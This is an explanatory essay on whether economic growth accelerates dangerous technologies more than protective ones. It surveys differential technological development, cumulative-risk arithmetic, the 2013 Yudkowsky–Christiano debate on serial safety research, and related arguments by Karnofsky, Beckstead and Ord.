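# Does economic growth speed up dangerous technologies more than protective ones?

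## The question and the terms it needs

Economic growth and technological progress have brought people longer lives and higher incomes, but also nuclear weapons and the means to alter viruses. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about how these effects combine. Some hold that broad progress speeds up dangerous inventions more than the knowledge and institutions needed to handle them. Others hold that growth makes a society safe because a richer society can pay for protection. Both groups are concerned with dangers on the largest scale, usually called existential risks.

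Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A world war fought with conventional weapons is global, but humanity could recover from it. An existential risk is a global risk from which humanity could not recover, either because it would go extinct or because it would lose its prospects just as completely and permanently. Bostrom thought there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from comets and asteroids. He counted the first detonation of an atomic bomb as the first human-made existential risk, because there was some concern at the time that it would ignite the atmosphere.

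Bostrom's clause about lost prospects makes a permanent failure to develop technology an existential disaster in its own right, so under his definition halting progress for ever cannot be the safe option. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a narrower definition, counting only catastrophes that kill everyone or permanently reduce global welfare to about zero. A world that stagnated at today's incomes would not have suffered a catastrophe in their sense, though it might remain exposed to one.

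### Three questions that need separate answers

People who argue about growth and existential risk are often answering different questions. One is whether technological progress raises total existential risk, and the answer for the past need not hold for the future. Another is whether general economic growth helps dangerous work more than protective work. A third, practical question is whether anyone can change that balance on purpose.

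Answering any one of these questions leaves the others open. Even when growth helps dangerous and protective work equally, risk may still rise for a long time if the dangerous inventions are easier to make. If growth helps dangerous work more, a funder who can direct research might offset that advantage, while a funder who can't direct it can only choose between more growth and less.

In a hypothetical case, a dangerous technology is due in 25 years and its remedy in 20. If all research moves twice as fast, the danger arrives after 12.5 years and the remedy after 10. The remedy still comes first, but its head start shrinks from five years to two and a half. If only the dangerous research moves twice as fast, the danger arrives after 12.5 years and the remedy after 20, leaving the world exposed for seven and a half years. The order of arrival can change only when one line of research speeds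 up more than the other.

"Broad acceleration" here means a speed-up of technology or growth across all fields. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use "sector-neutral acceleration" in much the same sense in their working paper, which has the same title as their later slides. Real growth is messier than the invented case. Nobody knows the dates, a boom may not speed up both lines of research equally, and the smaller head start could matter if a remedy needs years to reach the people it protects.

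### The "differential" concepts

The phrase "differential technological development" comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper. He proposed it because he thought a fully effective ban would be exceedingly difficult if a technology is commercially valuable and needs neither rare materials nor large factories. With some technologies, such as a microscopic destructive robot that copies itself in the wild, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But he thought people can influence how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He therefore recommended holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that would mean developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics early, and biological weapons as late as possible. He regarded work that advances attack and defence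 equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country does it.

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, instead of changing the pace of all technology. This definition is hard to apply. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) pointed out that the concept is older than the phrase, and he doubted that the category is clear enough to guide funding. Many analysts of the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States argued that a country behind such a shield would be more likely to strike first, even though a shield seems protective. Bostrom himself put superintelligence (a machine intellect far beyond the human one) among the technologies worth hurrying, since it would help against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would class it that way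 today. Calling a technology protective requires a forecast of how people will use it, and well-informed people disagree about such forecasts.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, widened Bostrom's concept. They thought that a good outcome from a rapid advance of AI to superintelligence depended on more than the order of inventions. Certain problems in decision theory (the theory of rational choice) and the theory of value also had to be solved before anyone built such a system. They therefore used the term "differential intellectual progress", which means putting risk-reducing intellectual progress ahead of risk-increasing progress. The term covers philosophy and social science as well as technology, so Bostrom's concept is a special case of it. Tomasik adopted the term in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*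 (2013) and tentatively suggested advancing social science and a cosmopolitan outlook relative to technology as a whole. Under that proposal, technology in general counts as risk-increasing on average, with many exceptions. Bostrom's concept could not express this because it only compares one technology with another.

By this time some writers were using a third phrase, "differential progress", without saying whether it meant anything new. In a post for Convergence Analysis, Aird tried to distinguish the three terms by treating them as nested categories. Differential technological development is the narrowest and covers only useful inventions. Differential intellectual progress adds ideas and understanding of every sort. Differential progress includes any lasting change that raises or lowers risk, such as the adoption of democracy in a country whose people already understand what it is. "Progress"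 here doesn't imply improvement, so the spread of nationalism could count as an example that increases risk.

Aird conceded that the boundaries are fuzzy, since putting an idea into practice usually takes some new thinking too. Aird listed economic growth both among developments that might reduce risk and among those that might increase it, because its effects are particularly disputed. Aird also distinguished reducing risk from doing good. For example, giving out bednets may be well worth the money because it prevents infant deaths, whatever its effect on existential risk.

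### Level of wealth and rate of growth

The rate of growth is easily confused with the level of wealth. The level is how much a society produces at a given time, and the rate is how quickly that amount rises. Two societies can reach the same level at very different speeds.

Growth plausibly lowers danger by increasing trade, which makes people more sympathetic to foreigners, by promoting democracy, and by giving people the security to think about the longer term. But Tomasik observed in his essay that these benefits seem to come from the absolute amount of output, not from how fast output increases. Evidence that rich countries are more careful than poor ones concerns levels of wealth, so it does not show whether a world that reaches a given level quickly is more or less wise when it gets there than one that reaches it slowly.

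The relevant measure is how much wisdom the world has per unit of GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The exact question depends on what determines when the danger arrives. Tomasik considered the case of advanced AI. If it arrives when the world economy reaches a certain size, the question is whether a given percentage rise in GDP brings more wisdom under fast growth or slow growth. If it arrives after the world has produced a certain total over its history, even a stagnant economy will eventually reach that total. In that case, faster growth would leave the world wiser when AI arrives if wisdom grew only when GDP grew, an assumption Tomasik called obviously unrealistic.

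Economists similarly distinguish two kinds of speed-up. In a temporary level effect, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the term, technology advances faster now and slower later, so its lead over the old schedule fades. In an acceleration, technology passes more quickly through some range of levels, and no later slowdown offsets the time gained. A recession followed by a full recovery is a temporary level effect in the opposite direction. It delays inventions for a while but leaves the later schedule unchanged.

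### Risk over time

To compare a fast world with a slow one, one needs a way to add up danger over time. The hazard rate is the probability of an existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Cumulative risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner write as X, is the hazard rate added up over all future time. The chance of survival is then

S = e^(−X).

The same arithmetic works over a limited period. In the reference scenario of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a model of AI development, the hazard adds up to the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, so the chance of surviving the period is one in four and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

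Under this formula, a constant hazard rate above zero, however small, adds up to infinity over an endless future, so the chance of surviving forever is zero. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the hazard rate falls towards zero quickly enough for the sum to stay finite. A policy that raises the hazard rate this decade may still lower cumulative risk if it brings forward a time when the rate is low. Claims about near-term danger and claims about eventual survival can therefore seem to conflict when both are true.

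The effect of speed also depends on where the danger comes from. State risk is danger that accrues for as long as a society stays at a given level of technology. Transition risk, or step risk, is danger that comes from developing or introducing a new technology. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, with some earlier mentions. It illustrates state risk with asteroids, since an impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact by 2029 because there is one more year in which it can happen. The seven and a half exposed years in the invented case carry state risk, so shortening them would help. For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the examples of a frontier virology laboratory and of building an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. Delaying such a step need not make it safer. In the reference scenario of *Safety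 Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, half of the cumulative hazard is state risk.

Two further terms describe the path of the hazard rate. The time of perils is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now and will fall to a low level if humanity survives this period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner associate the idea with Derek Parfit, Carl Sagan and Toby Ord, among others, and remark that writers have defended it surprisingly little, given its importance. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the phrase more loosely, for a period of raised annual mortality estimated from pandemic forecasts. Most of those pandemics would fall far short of extinction.

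An existential risk Kuznets curve is a path on which the hazard rate first rises and then falls as wealth grows. It is named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar curve for income inequality. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) obtains such a path in a model of directed technical change, the branch of economics that studies which technologies research improves and why. In the middle of the curve, society has technology that could destroy it but is not yet rich enough to be willing to spend enough on safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that a failure of coordination could prevent the later fall. A Kuznets curve would explain why a time of perils ends, but new protective inventions might also end one without any change in what people are willing to pay.

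### Who has asked, and why

Donors face this question when they choose between causes. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, Collier and Crawford debated it on behalf of two movements: effective altruism, which tries to find where money does the most good, and the progress movement, which wants more science, technology and growth. Collier estimated that each dollar given to the best charities of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, saves about a three-thousandth of a life. Donors who fund existential risk reduction instead have to justify forgoing that benefit. If poverty relief also makes poor countries grow, it matters how that growth affects existential risk. Most of it is catch-up growth, which comes from adopting what richer countries already use. It may affect existential risk quite differently from frontier growth, which comes from new inventions.

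In the same exchange, Collier argued that if society had only a single dial for progress, then of course progress would look better than no progress, but that an ability to steer it would open up other choices. Crawford agreed that there is no single dial, but replied that the hard part is knowing in advance which technologies will do harm and which programmes will promote which kind.

Growth economists see the question as an extension of a familiar trade-off between the consumption that technology adds and the danger it may pose to consumers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) describe a growing literature that weighs these effects but assumes that stagnation is perfectly safe. In the December version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, they drop that assumption and allow for risk from technology that already exists.

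AI researchers ask about a narrower balance, between safety research, which aims to make a technology controllable or harmless, and capability research, which aims to make it more powerful. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted safety research to progress faster than capability research, so that safe superhuman AI would come before unsafe superhuman AI. The effect of growth on this balance depends largely on how much extra people and money speed up each kind of research. Work is serial when each step depends on earlier ones, so adding people shortens it little, and parallel when many people can work on different parts at once. If safety research is more serial than capability research, a boom that doubles the staff of both will speed up capability research more.

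## Whether safety work gains less than risky work from extra people and money

On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, the claim that safety research depends more than capability research on steps done in sequence became an argument against economic growth. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote that he had grown up seeing growth as a huge part of human welfare. He still thought this was roughly right for a world of steady technological progress, but doubted that it held for a world on the way to advanced AI.

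"FAI" stands for Friendly AI, his name for a very capable AI whose goals remain good for people as it rewrites and improves itself. He called any other very capable AI unfriendly.

### The argument and its caveat

The argument assumes that the long-run future depends mainly on which kind of AI comes first. Yudkowsky thought the most likely reason for failing to get Friendly AI was the amount of serial research it required. Researchers would have to work out how a system can change itself repeatedly and still keep its goals, and might also have to work out how to give it the right goals in the first place. He expected this work to be mathematical and to depend on insights that build on one another.

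Building an unfriendly AI doesn't require such a theory. Its builders can assemble it from many pieces that separate teams develop at the same time, and use computing power to make up for what they don't understand. Growth brings people, money and computers to AI research in general. On these premises, it speeds up unfriendly AI more than it speeds up safety work. Yudkowsky wished for a world in which unfriendly AI was due in 2055 instead of 2035, and asked his readers whether worlds with 1 percent annual growth had better prospects than worlds with 4 percent.

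He expected some readers to answer that a richer world would give more to Friendly AI, produce more geniuses and perhaps find ways to raise human intelligence sooner. He replied to each point that the same growth also funds AI research generally, most of which he thought was pushing towards unfriendly AI.

Yudkowsky did not propose deliberately slowing the economy, and in a note added to the post he wrote that such attempts would probably have very small effects and that many would be risky. He wanted to know whether a conscientious person should seize or avoid opportunities to help the world economy grow. He accepted an exception for start-up founders who give away a noticeable share of the wealth their companies create, because the gift adds far more to the funding of a tiny safety field than the start-up adds to world growth.

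### A worked example

Invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Take again a dangerous technology that is due in 25 years and a remedy that is due in 20. Suppose that research time falls with the size of the workforce raised to a power:

T = T₀ / k^p

Here T₀ is the time the work would take with the present staff, k is the factor by which the staff grows, and p is the power. If p is 1, doubling the staff halves the time. If p is 0, extra people make no difference.

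If p is 1 for the dangerous work and 0.3 for the safety work, a boom that doubles both workforces brings the danger forward to 12.5 years and the remedy to 16.2. The danger now arrives first, even though both workforces grew by the same proportion. For the remedy to arrive first again, the safety field would need almost five times its original staff instead of twice. A 1 percent increase in both workforces shortens the remedy's five-year lead by only about ten weeks.

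For the order to flip, the two powers must also differ by a large amount. If both workforces double, the remedy still arrives first unless its power is at least about 0.32 lower than that of the dangerous work. However, work that must be done in sequence would be harder to speed up than the formula implies. If 12 of the 20 years go to steps that can't be split among workers, doubling the staff cuts the total to 16 years, and even a tenfold increase cuts it only to 12.8.

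Other numbers reverse the result. Suppose the risky field already has so much money that newcomers add little, so its power is 0.3, while the safety field is short of people and has a power of 0.5. Suppose also that the boom doubles the risky field's staff and triples the safety field's. The danger then arrives after 20.3 years and the remedy after 11.5, so the remedy's lead grows from five years to almost nine.

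How much economic growth speeds up each field depends on how much the field's staff grows and how much the extra staff shorten the work. For small changes, the percentage of time saved is roughly the percentage increase in staff multiplied by p. The case for slower growth requires this product to be larger for the dangerous work. Yudkowsky gave reasons for thinking that p is larger for the dangerous work, but none for thinking that the two workforces would grow at the same rate.

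### A long chain of claims

In the comments on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that the argument works only if every claim in a long list is true. He thought nobody could defend giving any one of them a probability above one half, and he put the probability that all of them are true below 1 percent. Yudkowsky replied with his own odds.

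| Christiano's claim | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|
| Future welfare depends mainly on whether AI is friendly | Between 5:1 and 10:1 in favour |
| AI will come quite soon, and relevant work has begun | Irrelevant, since 80 years would not be obviously enough either |
| Friendliness depends mainly on a theory of stable goals, and the main difficulty of that theory is its serial depth | A single claim (Christiano had counted two), between 2:1 and 4:1 in favour |
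| A 1 percent boost to the economy this year noticeably affects how parallel AI work is | Only the direction of the effect matters; 10:1 or better |

Multiplying Yudkowsky's odds as if the claims were independent gives a probability between about 50 and 66 percent. Most of the remaining doubt concerns serial depth, which he called the main weak point. But he thought the opposite claim, that Friendly AI is the more parallel of the two, had even less support.

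He also thought Christiano's method was misleading and called it an "unpacking fallacy". A critic can make almost any event look improbable by splitting one route to it into many steps and leaving out the other routes. Someone could have done this to the moon landing before it happened. Christiano replied that he saw no fallacy, because the argument did describe one specific causal path, whereas growth could have many other effects.

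Chris Hallquist, another participant, looked for psychological research on the question and found that people rate death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" as more probable than death from natural causes, though the two descriptions mean the same thing. Those experiments mostly split an event into alternatives, while Christiano had split an argument into requirements that must all hold. Nick Beckstead observed in the same thread that such results show people are inconsistent but don't show which way of asking is better. They therefore don't settle whether 1 percent or 50 percent is the more sensible figure.

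Christiano disagreed more deeply about the size of the effect. He guessed that, even if the whole argument were correct, a 1 percent boost lasting one year would make the future about 0.002 percent worse. Because he thought the argument was unlikely to be correct, he lowered this estimate to 0.00002 percent. He expected the benefit from a lower risk of war alone to be several orders of magnitude larger.

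Yudkowsky considered the size of the effect irrelevant. He argued that if the future depends on AI, growth matters in the long run only through its effect on AI, so the direction of that effect decides whether growth is good. But this assumes that growth affects AI mainly through how much work is done in parallel. Christiano replied that war, education and the quality of public debate also influence how people build AI. In a better-educated society, for example, someone deciding whether to run a risky system might be more likely to wait. This was part of his general argument for progress, that growth speeds up what people are trying to do more than it speeds up wars and accidents.

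Yudkowsky answered that people would face such a decision at a particular level of scientific development, and that a faster-growing world would reach that level having done less serial thinking. He wrote that the right comparison was between the actual world of 2013 and one that had reached the same level of development by 2003. That comparison is fair, but it doesn't rule out Christiano's mechanism, because a world that reached 2013's technology ten years early might also have had fewer wars on the way. Yudkowsky conceded that the many plausible benefits of growth might together reverse his conclusion. He and Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum who had also favoured slow growth, were both less sure of that view by the end of the discussion.

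Christiano's objection about timing depended more on when he made it. He asked whether economic progress in 1600 had mainly affected how parallel AI work was. A million extra knowledge workers who arrived one year and left the next would make AI research more parallel only if much of the relevant research took place that year, and in 2013 he thought that unlikely. His doubt was reasonable then, but it is weaker now that companies employ large staffs to build advanced AI.

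### More researchers, or more work from each one

The researcher Katja Grace granted the other premises but denied that growth makes research more parallel. She argued that growth without much population growth means each person gets more done in a lifetime, so one researcher can do in sequence what several would otherwise have done side by side. Self-driving cars and better coffee lids, for example, both leave researchers more time for research. In effect, each researcher works for longer before a newcomer takes over and has to learn everything afresh. On her account, growth is like slowing time down, and it helps serial work most.

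The worked example assumed that the number of researchers doubled. If growth instead lets each researcher finish every step twice as fast, both research times halve, whatever the powers are, and the remedy still comes first. Grace's reply is therefore strong when growth raises output per researcher, but weaker when growth pays for more researchers, as happens when investors put a lot of money into a field. The time researchers can save on chores is also limited, because a researcher who no longer drives gains nothing from a better car. Grace acknowledged that growth might speed up many things without speeding up people's ability to think and prepare, though she did not find this obvious.

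Dai gave a reason to prefer slow growth that does not depend on which kind of work is easier to do in parallel. In his example, unfriendly AI needs 1,000 units of work and gets 10 a year, while Friendly AI needs 2,000 and gets 1. Without growth, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years, when the work on Friendly AI is only 5 percent complete. If both efforts grow by 5 percent a year, unfriendly AI arrives after about 35 years, with Friendly AI again 5 percent complete. In both cases Friendly AI is not finished in time unless something changes the proportions first, and growth leaves much less time for that to happen.

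Yudkowsky added that the change would probably come from the movement around rationality and effective altruism, which was growing faster than the economy. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt considered this the strongest argument that growth might be bad at the time. He said its strength depends on how much a faster economy would also speed up the movement. If the movement sped up by the same proportion as the economy, it would be no less advanced when AI arrived than under slower growth. He guessed that faster growth would speed up the movement, but less than proportionally. He was less confident about the second part of that guess, and he did not know how anyone could measure the effect.

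### Scarce talent and crowded fields

Dai also suspected that giving an AI the right goals is harder than keeping its goals stable while it improves itself, whereas Yudkowsky had put more weight on stability. Keeping goals stable seemed to Dai a technical problem, and a safety project could eventually recruit from the world's many technically talented people. Choosing and transferring the goals seemed more philosophical, and he saw much less untapped philosophical talent. If Dai was right, a boom that trains many more engineers does little for the hardest part of safety research. That would support Yudkowsky's conclusion whether or not safety work is serial, because the right people are scarce.

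Having better researchers may have a different effect from having more of them. When a reader raised the possibility of genetically engineered geniuses, Yudkowsky replied that smarter researchers would probably help Friendly AI more than unfriendly AI. He thought this difference was even larger than the difference in serial depth, meaning how many steps must be done one after another. On that view, growth that improves education could help safety research even if growth that only adds researchers does not.

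Cotton-Barratt doubted that serial work is as hard to share as Yudkowsky supposed. He argued that institutions such as peer review already let many people contribute to work that would naturally proceed in sequence, which has helped mathematicians explore new areas quickly. He therefore expected extra work on Friendly AI to be only slightly less effective than it first appears. His example is persuasive because mathematics was Yudkowsky's own model for safety research. However, peer review requires circulating results, and Yudkowsky worried that some results would help people build unfriendly AI. Yudkowsky thought a competent government might run a secret project with thousands of researchers, like the Manhattan Project. This would let more researchers work in parallel without leaks, but it might not remove the serial steps, and he usually regarded it as politically impossible.

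A commenter called Vaniver suggested that people tend to see their own work as more serial than it is and other people's as more parallel. As a test, Vaniver proposed asking researchers whether they would rather have two copies of themselves working for six months or one working for a year. The more serial the work, the better the single year looks. Yudkowsky worked on Friendly AI himself, so this bias, if real, would favour his conclusion, though it does not show that he was wrong.

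The reversed example above follows an objection from another commenter, jimrandomh, who wrote that semiconductor research was "saturated with money" and research on Friendly AI was not. He argued that the semiconductor industry had probably used up more of its gains from parallel work, so speeding up or slowing down the whole economy would have little effect on progress in chips. Yudkowsky replied that unfriendly AI depends mostly on the total volume of parallel research, so growth would bring it closer even if chips improved on a fixed schedule.

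One weakness of the formula is that it gives each field a fixed power, when in practice the power may fall as more people join. The first ten people in a neglected field can each take a different problem, but the ten-thousandth person in a crowded field probably can't find one that nobody else is working on. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the nature of the problems, and jimrandomh's on how many people already work on them. Both could be right, in which case a small safety field would gain a lot from new staff at first and much less later.

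### How growth reaches each field

The answer also depends on how much each workforce grows when the economy does. In the comments on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Cotton-Barratt called this comparison the most important question, even for someone who accepts most of Yudkowsky's premises. He leaned towards thinking that safety would gain more, because AI research can bring short-term profits and so attracts funding in any case, whereas safety research is a luxury in the short term, and more prosperous societies spend proportionally more on such luxuries. Tomasik similarly suggests, in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, that a country on a tight budget might drop risk analysis when it develops new technologies. Neither writer gave data on research spending.

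Tomasik also reported the researcher Carl Shulman's point that progress in AI may be only loosely connected to overall economic growth. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter called Kawoomba had argued that research is such a small part of world output that other influences can easily outweigh the effect of GDP, and that states have traditionally spent far more on it than companies. Kawoomba's example was a cold war between China and the United States, which would slow growth but speed up research on technologies with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed that almost any influence could dominate such a small part of the economy.

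His agreement weakens the practical conclusion more than the theory. If AI research barely responds to GDP, a slower economy would do little to delay unfriendly AI, and a slowdown that led to conflict might hasten it. Yudkowsky distinguished computing power from growth in general. He was relieved when chip makers could no longer make individual processors much faster with each generation, and he was much surer that this was good news than that economic stagnation was.

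### What the economic estimates can show

The premise about serial work is a claim about p, the power in the worked example. Economists often allow for a power below 1 in their models of research, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's discoveries, so doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress. They call this duplication "stepping on toes". To estimate its effect, they have to separate it from the effect of discoveries becoming harder as the easy ones run out.

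*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), a widely cited paper, measures the two effects combined. It found that research productivity in the United States, meaning growth per unit of research effort, halves about every 13 years. The country therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

A simple model shows why this figure does not reveal p. Let growth be

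g = c × S^p / A^b

where S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology already reached, c is a constant, and b measures how quickly further discoveries become harder. Growth stays constant if S^p and A^b rise at the same rate, which requires

p × (growth rate of S) = b × g.

The record gives the growth rate of S, a little over 5 percent a year, and the growth rate g. From these we can work out only the ratio of p to b. For example, if p = 1 fits the record with some value of b, then p = 0.5 fits equally well with half that value. Evidence on p alone has to come from cases in which some fields or countries suddenly gained researchers while their existing knowledge stayed the same.

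The measurement does show that extra researchers in mature fields have produced much less additional progress than one would expect from their numbers, which fits jimrandomh's picture of crowded research. But it doesn't compare protective research with dangerous research, and the participants in the 2013 exchange relied on judgement for that comparison. An estimate would be hard to make because the output of safety research consists largely of accidents that don't happen, which are harder to measure than the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of a maize field.

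### Safe AI as theory and as experiment

Yudkowsky's judgement about serial depth also assumed that researchers would complete a mathematical theory of safe AI before anyone built the system. In 2025 and 2026, much of the work is experimental. Safety researchers test trained models for dangerous skills and deceptive behaviour, study the computations inside them, and try out methods of training and supervision. Different teams can do this at once, and many of the experiments need a lot of computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the 2026 model of AI development, examines how to divide advanced computing power between safety research and other uses, a question that would hardly arise if safety research were mainly mathematics. For this part of the field, p is probably higher than Yudkowsky assumed, and his claim that computing power mainly helps the unfriendly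 side is weaker.

His description of risky work has proved more accurate. Developers build the leading AI systems by training very large networks with enormous computing power, without a detailed theory of how the resulting systems work.

Experimental safety research can still be short of time, because some of it can't begin until another team has trained the model to be examined. If growth shortens the interval between models, a larger safety staff can run more tests in that interval, but it can't start sooner. If methods that work on present models fail on much more capable ones, researchers may still need something like the theory that Yudkowsky had in mind, and his serial argument would apply to that work.

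## Whether a uniform speed-up changes the long-run outcome

Yudkowsky's case against growth requires growth to help one kind of research more than the other. If growth helps both equally, the same inventions arrive in the same order, only sooner. Christiano, who had defended growth against Yudkowsky in 2013, concluded in a 2014 essay that the overall pace of progress matters far less for the distant future than most people suppose.

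### Why past progress is a poor guide

Christiano often heard academics, philanthropists and engineers argue that technological, economic and social progress has made people better off and better at coping with problems, so more progress should continue to do so. He accepted this argument for anyone who cares mainly about the next hundred years, or perhaps the next five hundred, and he thought society underrates the gains. He disagreed with people who draw the same conclusion while claiming to care about everyone who will ever live.

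Christiano objected that once we know why two things went together in the past, that explanation is a better guide to the future than the correlation. In the case of progress, the explanation is that better technology makes life better at the time and leads to still better technology later. This works only while there is more progress to make, and growth can't continue for as long as humanity might last. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's point that even at a hundredth of today's rate, growth that lasted for a hundredth of the Sun's remaining life would require each atom in the galaxy to be worth vastly more than the whole of modern society.

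After progress levels off, people will live in much the same conditions whether their ancestors reached that level early or late. If the world of 1800 had been like the world of 1900, life in the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but the events that followed 1900 would have happened a hundred years sooner.

Progress could still have a permanent effect if it helped humanity survive some danger. Christiano replied that people create almost all the problems that could permanently change human affairs, and that most of the danger lies in technologies they have yet to develop. Faster progress improves their ability to cope, but it also brings the problems forward at almost the same rate. He therefore thought that how fast people learn to solve problems, relative to how fast they learn to create them, matters much more than the overall rate of progress. He judged differential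 intellectual progress to be about ten times as important as intellectual progress in general, but offered no calculation for that figure.

He suspected that poverty relief speeds up progress and benefits people over the next 200 years. But he saw little reason to think that it improves society in the very long run, and he called the arguments that it does quite speculative. One reader accepted the factor of ten but replied that poverty programmes might still compete, because some can produce surprisingly large changes today.

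Christiano conceded that the pace of progress might itself affect the outcome. A society that advances quickly might work better and so handle the problems of each stage more competently, and he granted that there is some evidence that faster progress makes people nicer. But evidence about the benefits of wealth doesn't help here, because it concerns how rich a society is, not how fast it is advancing, and he thought any claim about the effects of pace would be speculative.

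### Karnofsky's case for a faster passage

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had argued the opposite a year earlier. His GiveWell post *Flow-through effects* (2013) is about the indirect results of helping people, such as what a child saved from malaria later does for others. He expected these effects to be good on the whole, because people who become richer and better informed can take on problems they previously had to leave alone. He pointed out that nearly every measure of the quality of life has improved since the Industrial Revolution. Feared side effects of technology have often receded too. For example, US emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, peaked in the mid-twentieth century and are now much lower. He allowed that humanity might have been safer from global catastrophes if it had never developed at all, but thought that "a faster rate seems safer than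 a slower rate from here".

In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that a correlation between wealth and good lives doesn't establish causation, and that showing that growth's indirect effects are good is far from showing that they are large. The sulphur example also fits Christiano's account. Industry created the problem and a richer society later dealt with it, but this doesn't show whether a faster-growing country would have ended up in a better position.

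Two months later, Karnofsky (2013), in *Empowerment and Catastrophic Risk*, gave a reason that depends less on the historical record. He supposed that enough development would eventually make the world much less vulnerable to catastrophe. If all development moves faster, less time passes between a danger appearing and its remedy appearing. Someone could design a highly dangerous pandemic sooner, but others could also contain one sooner. If the danger is due in 20 years and the remedy in 30, doubling the speed brings them in 10 and 15 years, which shortens the exposed period from 10 years to 5.

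The faster pace shortens the exposed period only if it lasts through that period. If the world jumps ahead by one year before the danger appears and then continues at its old speed, both dates come a year earlier and the exposed period is still ten years long.

Karnofsky also believed that nobody has yet imagined many of the worst risks, and that this makes general resources for anticipating and adapting to trouble more valuable. He admitted that slower development could be safer if people had identified a danger before it became technically possible and had a promising plan to avert it. In 2013 he knew of no compelling example, and he thought it much easier to plan for a danger that already exists.

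Karnofsky returned to the subject in GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014), where he argued that people who took tangible opportunities to do good have a far better record than people who acted on uncertain theories about the distant future. The developers of the steam engine, for example, weren't trying to shape the centuries ahead. The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* describes this as a common argument and notes that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart had made it decades before. Karnofsky said that the pattern holds even if we judge only by apparent effects on the far future. But most of that future hasn't happened yet. If the steam engine enriched ten generations but set off a chain of inventions that killed the twelfth, its record today would look the same.

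In a comment on the 2014 post, Tomasik wrote that speed matters only insofar as it affects the quality of the future. Karnofsky agreed, but the two differed over whether faster civilian technology improves the far future. Tomasik thought this claim needed more argument than the technology's benefits over the next few decades.

### Speeding up and changing direction

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, provided shared terms for describing these positions. He pictured the world's trajectory as a set of graphs showing wealth, technology, happiness and so on over time. Some actions move the world along its trajectory faster, while others change the trajectory. If Thomas Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so Edison sped things up. The US Constitution could easily have been different, and it is hard to amend,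 so the people who wrote it changed the trajectory.

Beckstead also distinguished broad attempts to shape the far future, such as better education for talented young people, from targeted ones, such as preventing an asteroid impact. Broad attempts rely on ripple effects that nobody can foresee, while targeted ones aim at something specific. In a talk that summer, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, he described the choice as between preparing for particular pivotal challenges and raising humanity's capacity to deal with a wide range of them. He left the choice open in his thesis because, he wrote, nobody knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary good works reach.

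Some broad efforts, such as improving political institutions or teaching children better values, could change the trajectory in ways that nobody planned in detail, rather than speed everything up uniformly. Christiano's argument therefore counts against broad acceleration but not against many other broad efforts. He favoured improving how people and institutions make decisions.

By Beckstead's estimates, even a small effect on survival could outweigh the direct benefits of speed. He gave humanity at least a 1 percent chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1 percent chance of lasting 100 trillion years, so its expected future is at least 10 billion years. Cutting existential risk by one in a million would then add 10,000 expected years, whereas he thought people could realistically speed up progress in this period by decades at best.

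He then worked out what a speed-up might do to the risk of nuclear war. He supposed a 1 percent chance of war between major nuclear powers in the next century, a 1 percent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear one, and a 1 percent chance that a major nuclear war causes extinction. If the world moved through the century's development in 99 years, the chance of the initial war would fall by a hundredth. The reduction in existential risk is

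0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 100 million,

which is worth 100 expected years. Beckstead called the calculation speculative and accepted that someone else might produce one with the opposite sign. It assumes that the chance of war builds up year by year. If wars came instead from the disruption that accompanies each new weapon, the shorter period would contain just as many new weapons and the gain would disappear.

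### Whether the end date moves

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord imagines a burst of progress that leaves the world permanently one year ahead of schedule in everything, including morals, politics and technology. The value of the burst depends on how it affects the date when humanity's history eventually ends, even though it seems to benefit every later generation if the quality of life keeps rising.

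Suppose first that the date is fixed by the calendar. The world skips one year at today's quality of life and gains an extra year at the final quality:

change in total value = value of a final year − value of a present year.

If the end date moves forward with progress, for example because a particular invention will destroy humanity soon after someone makes it, nothing replaces the skipped year:

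change in total value = − value of a present year.

In the second case, people enjoy each improvement a year earlier but also lose everything a year earlier. The loss always outweighs the gain, however much life improves before then.

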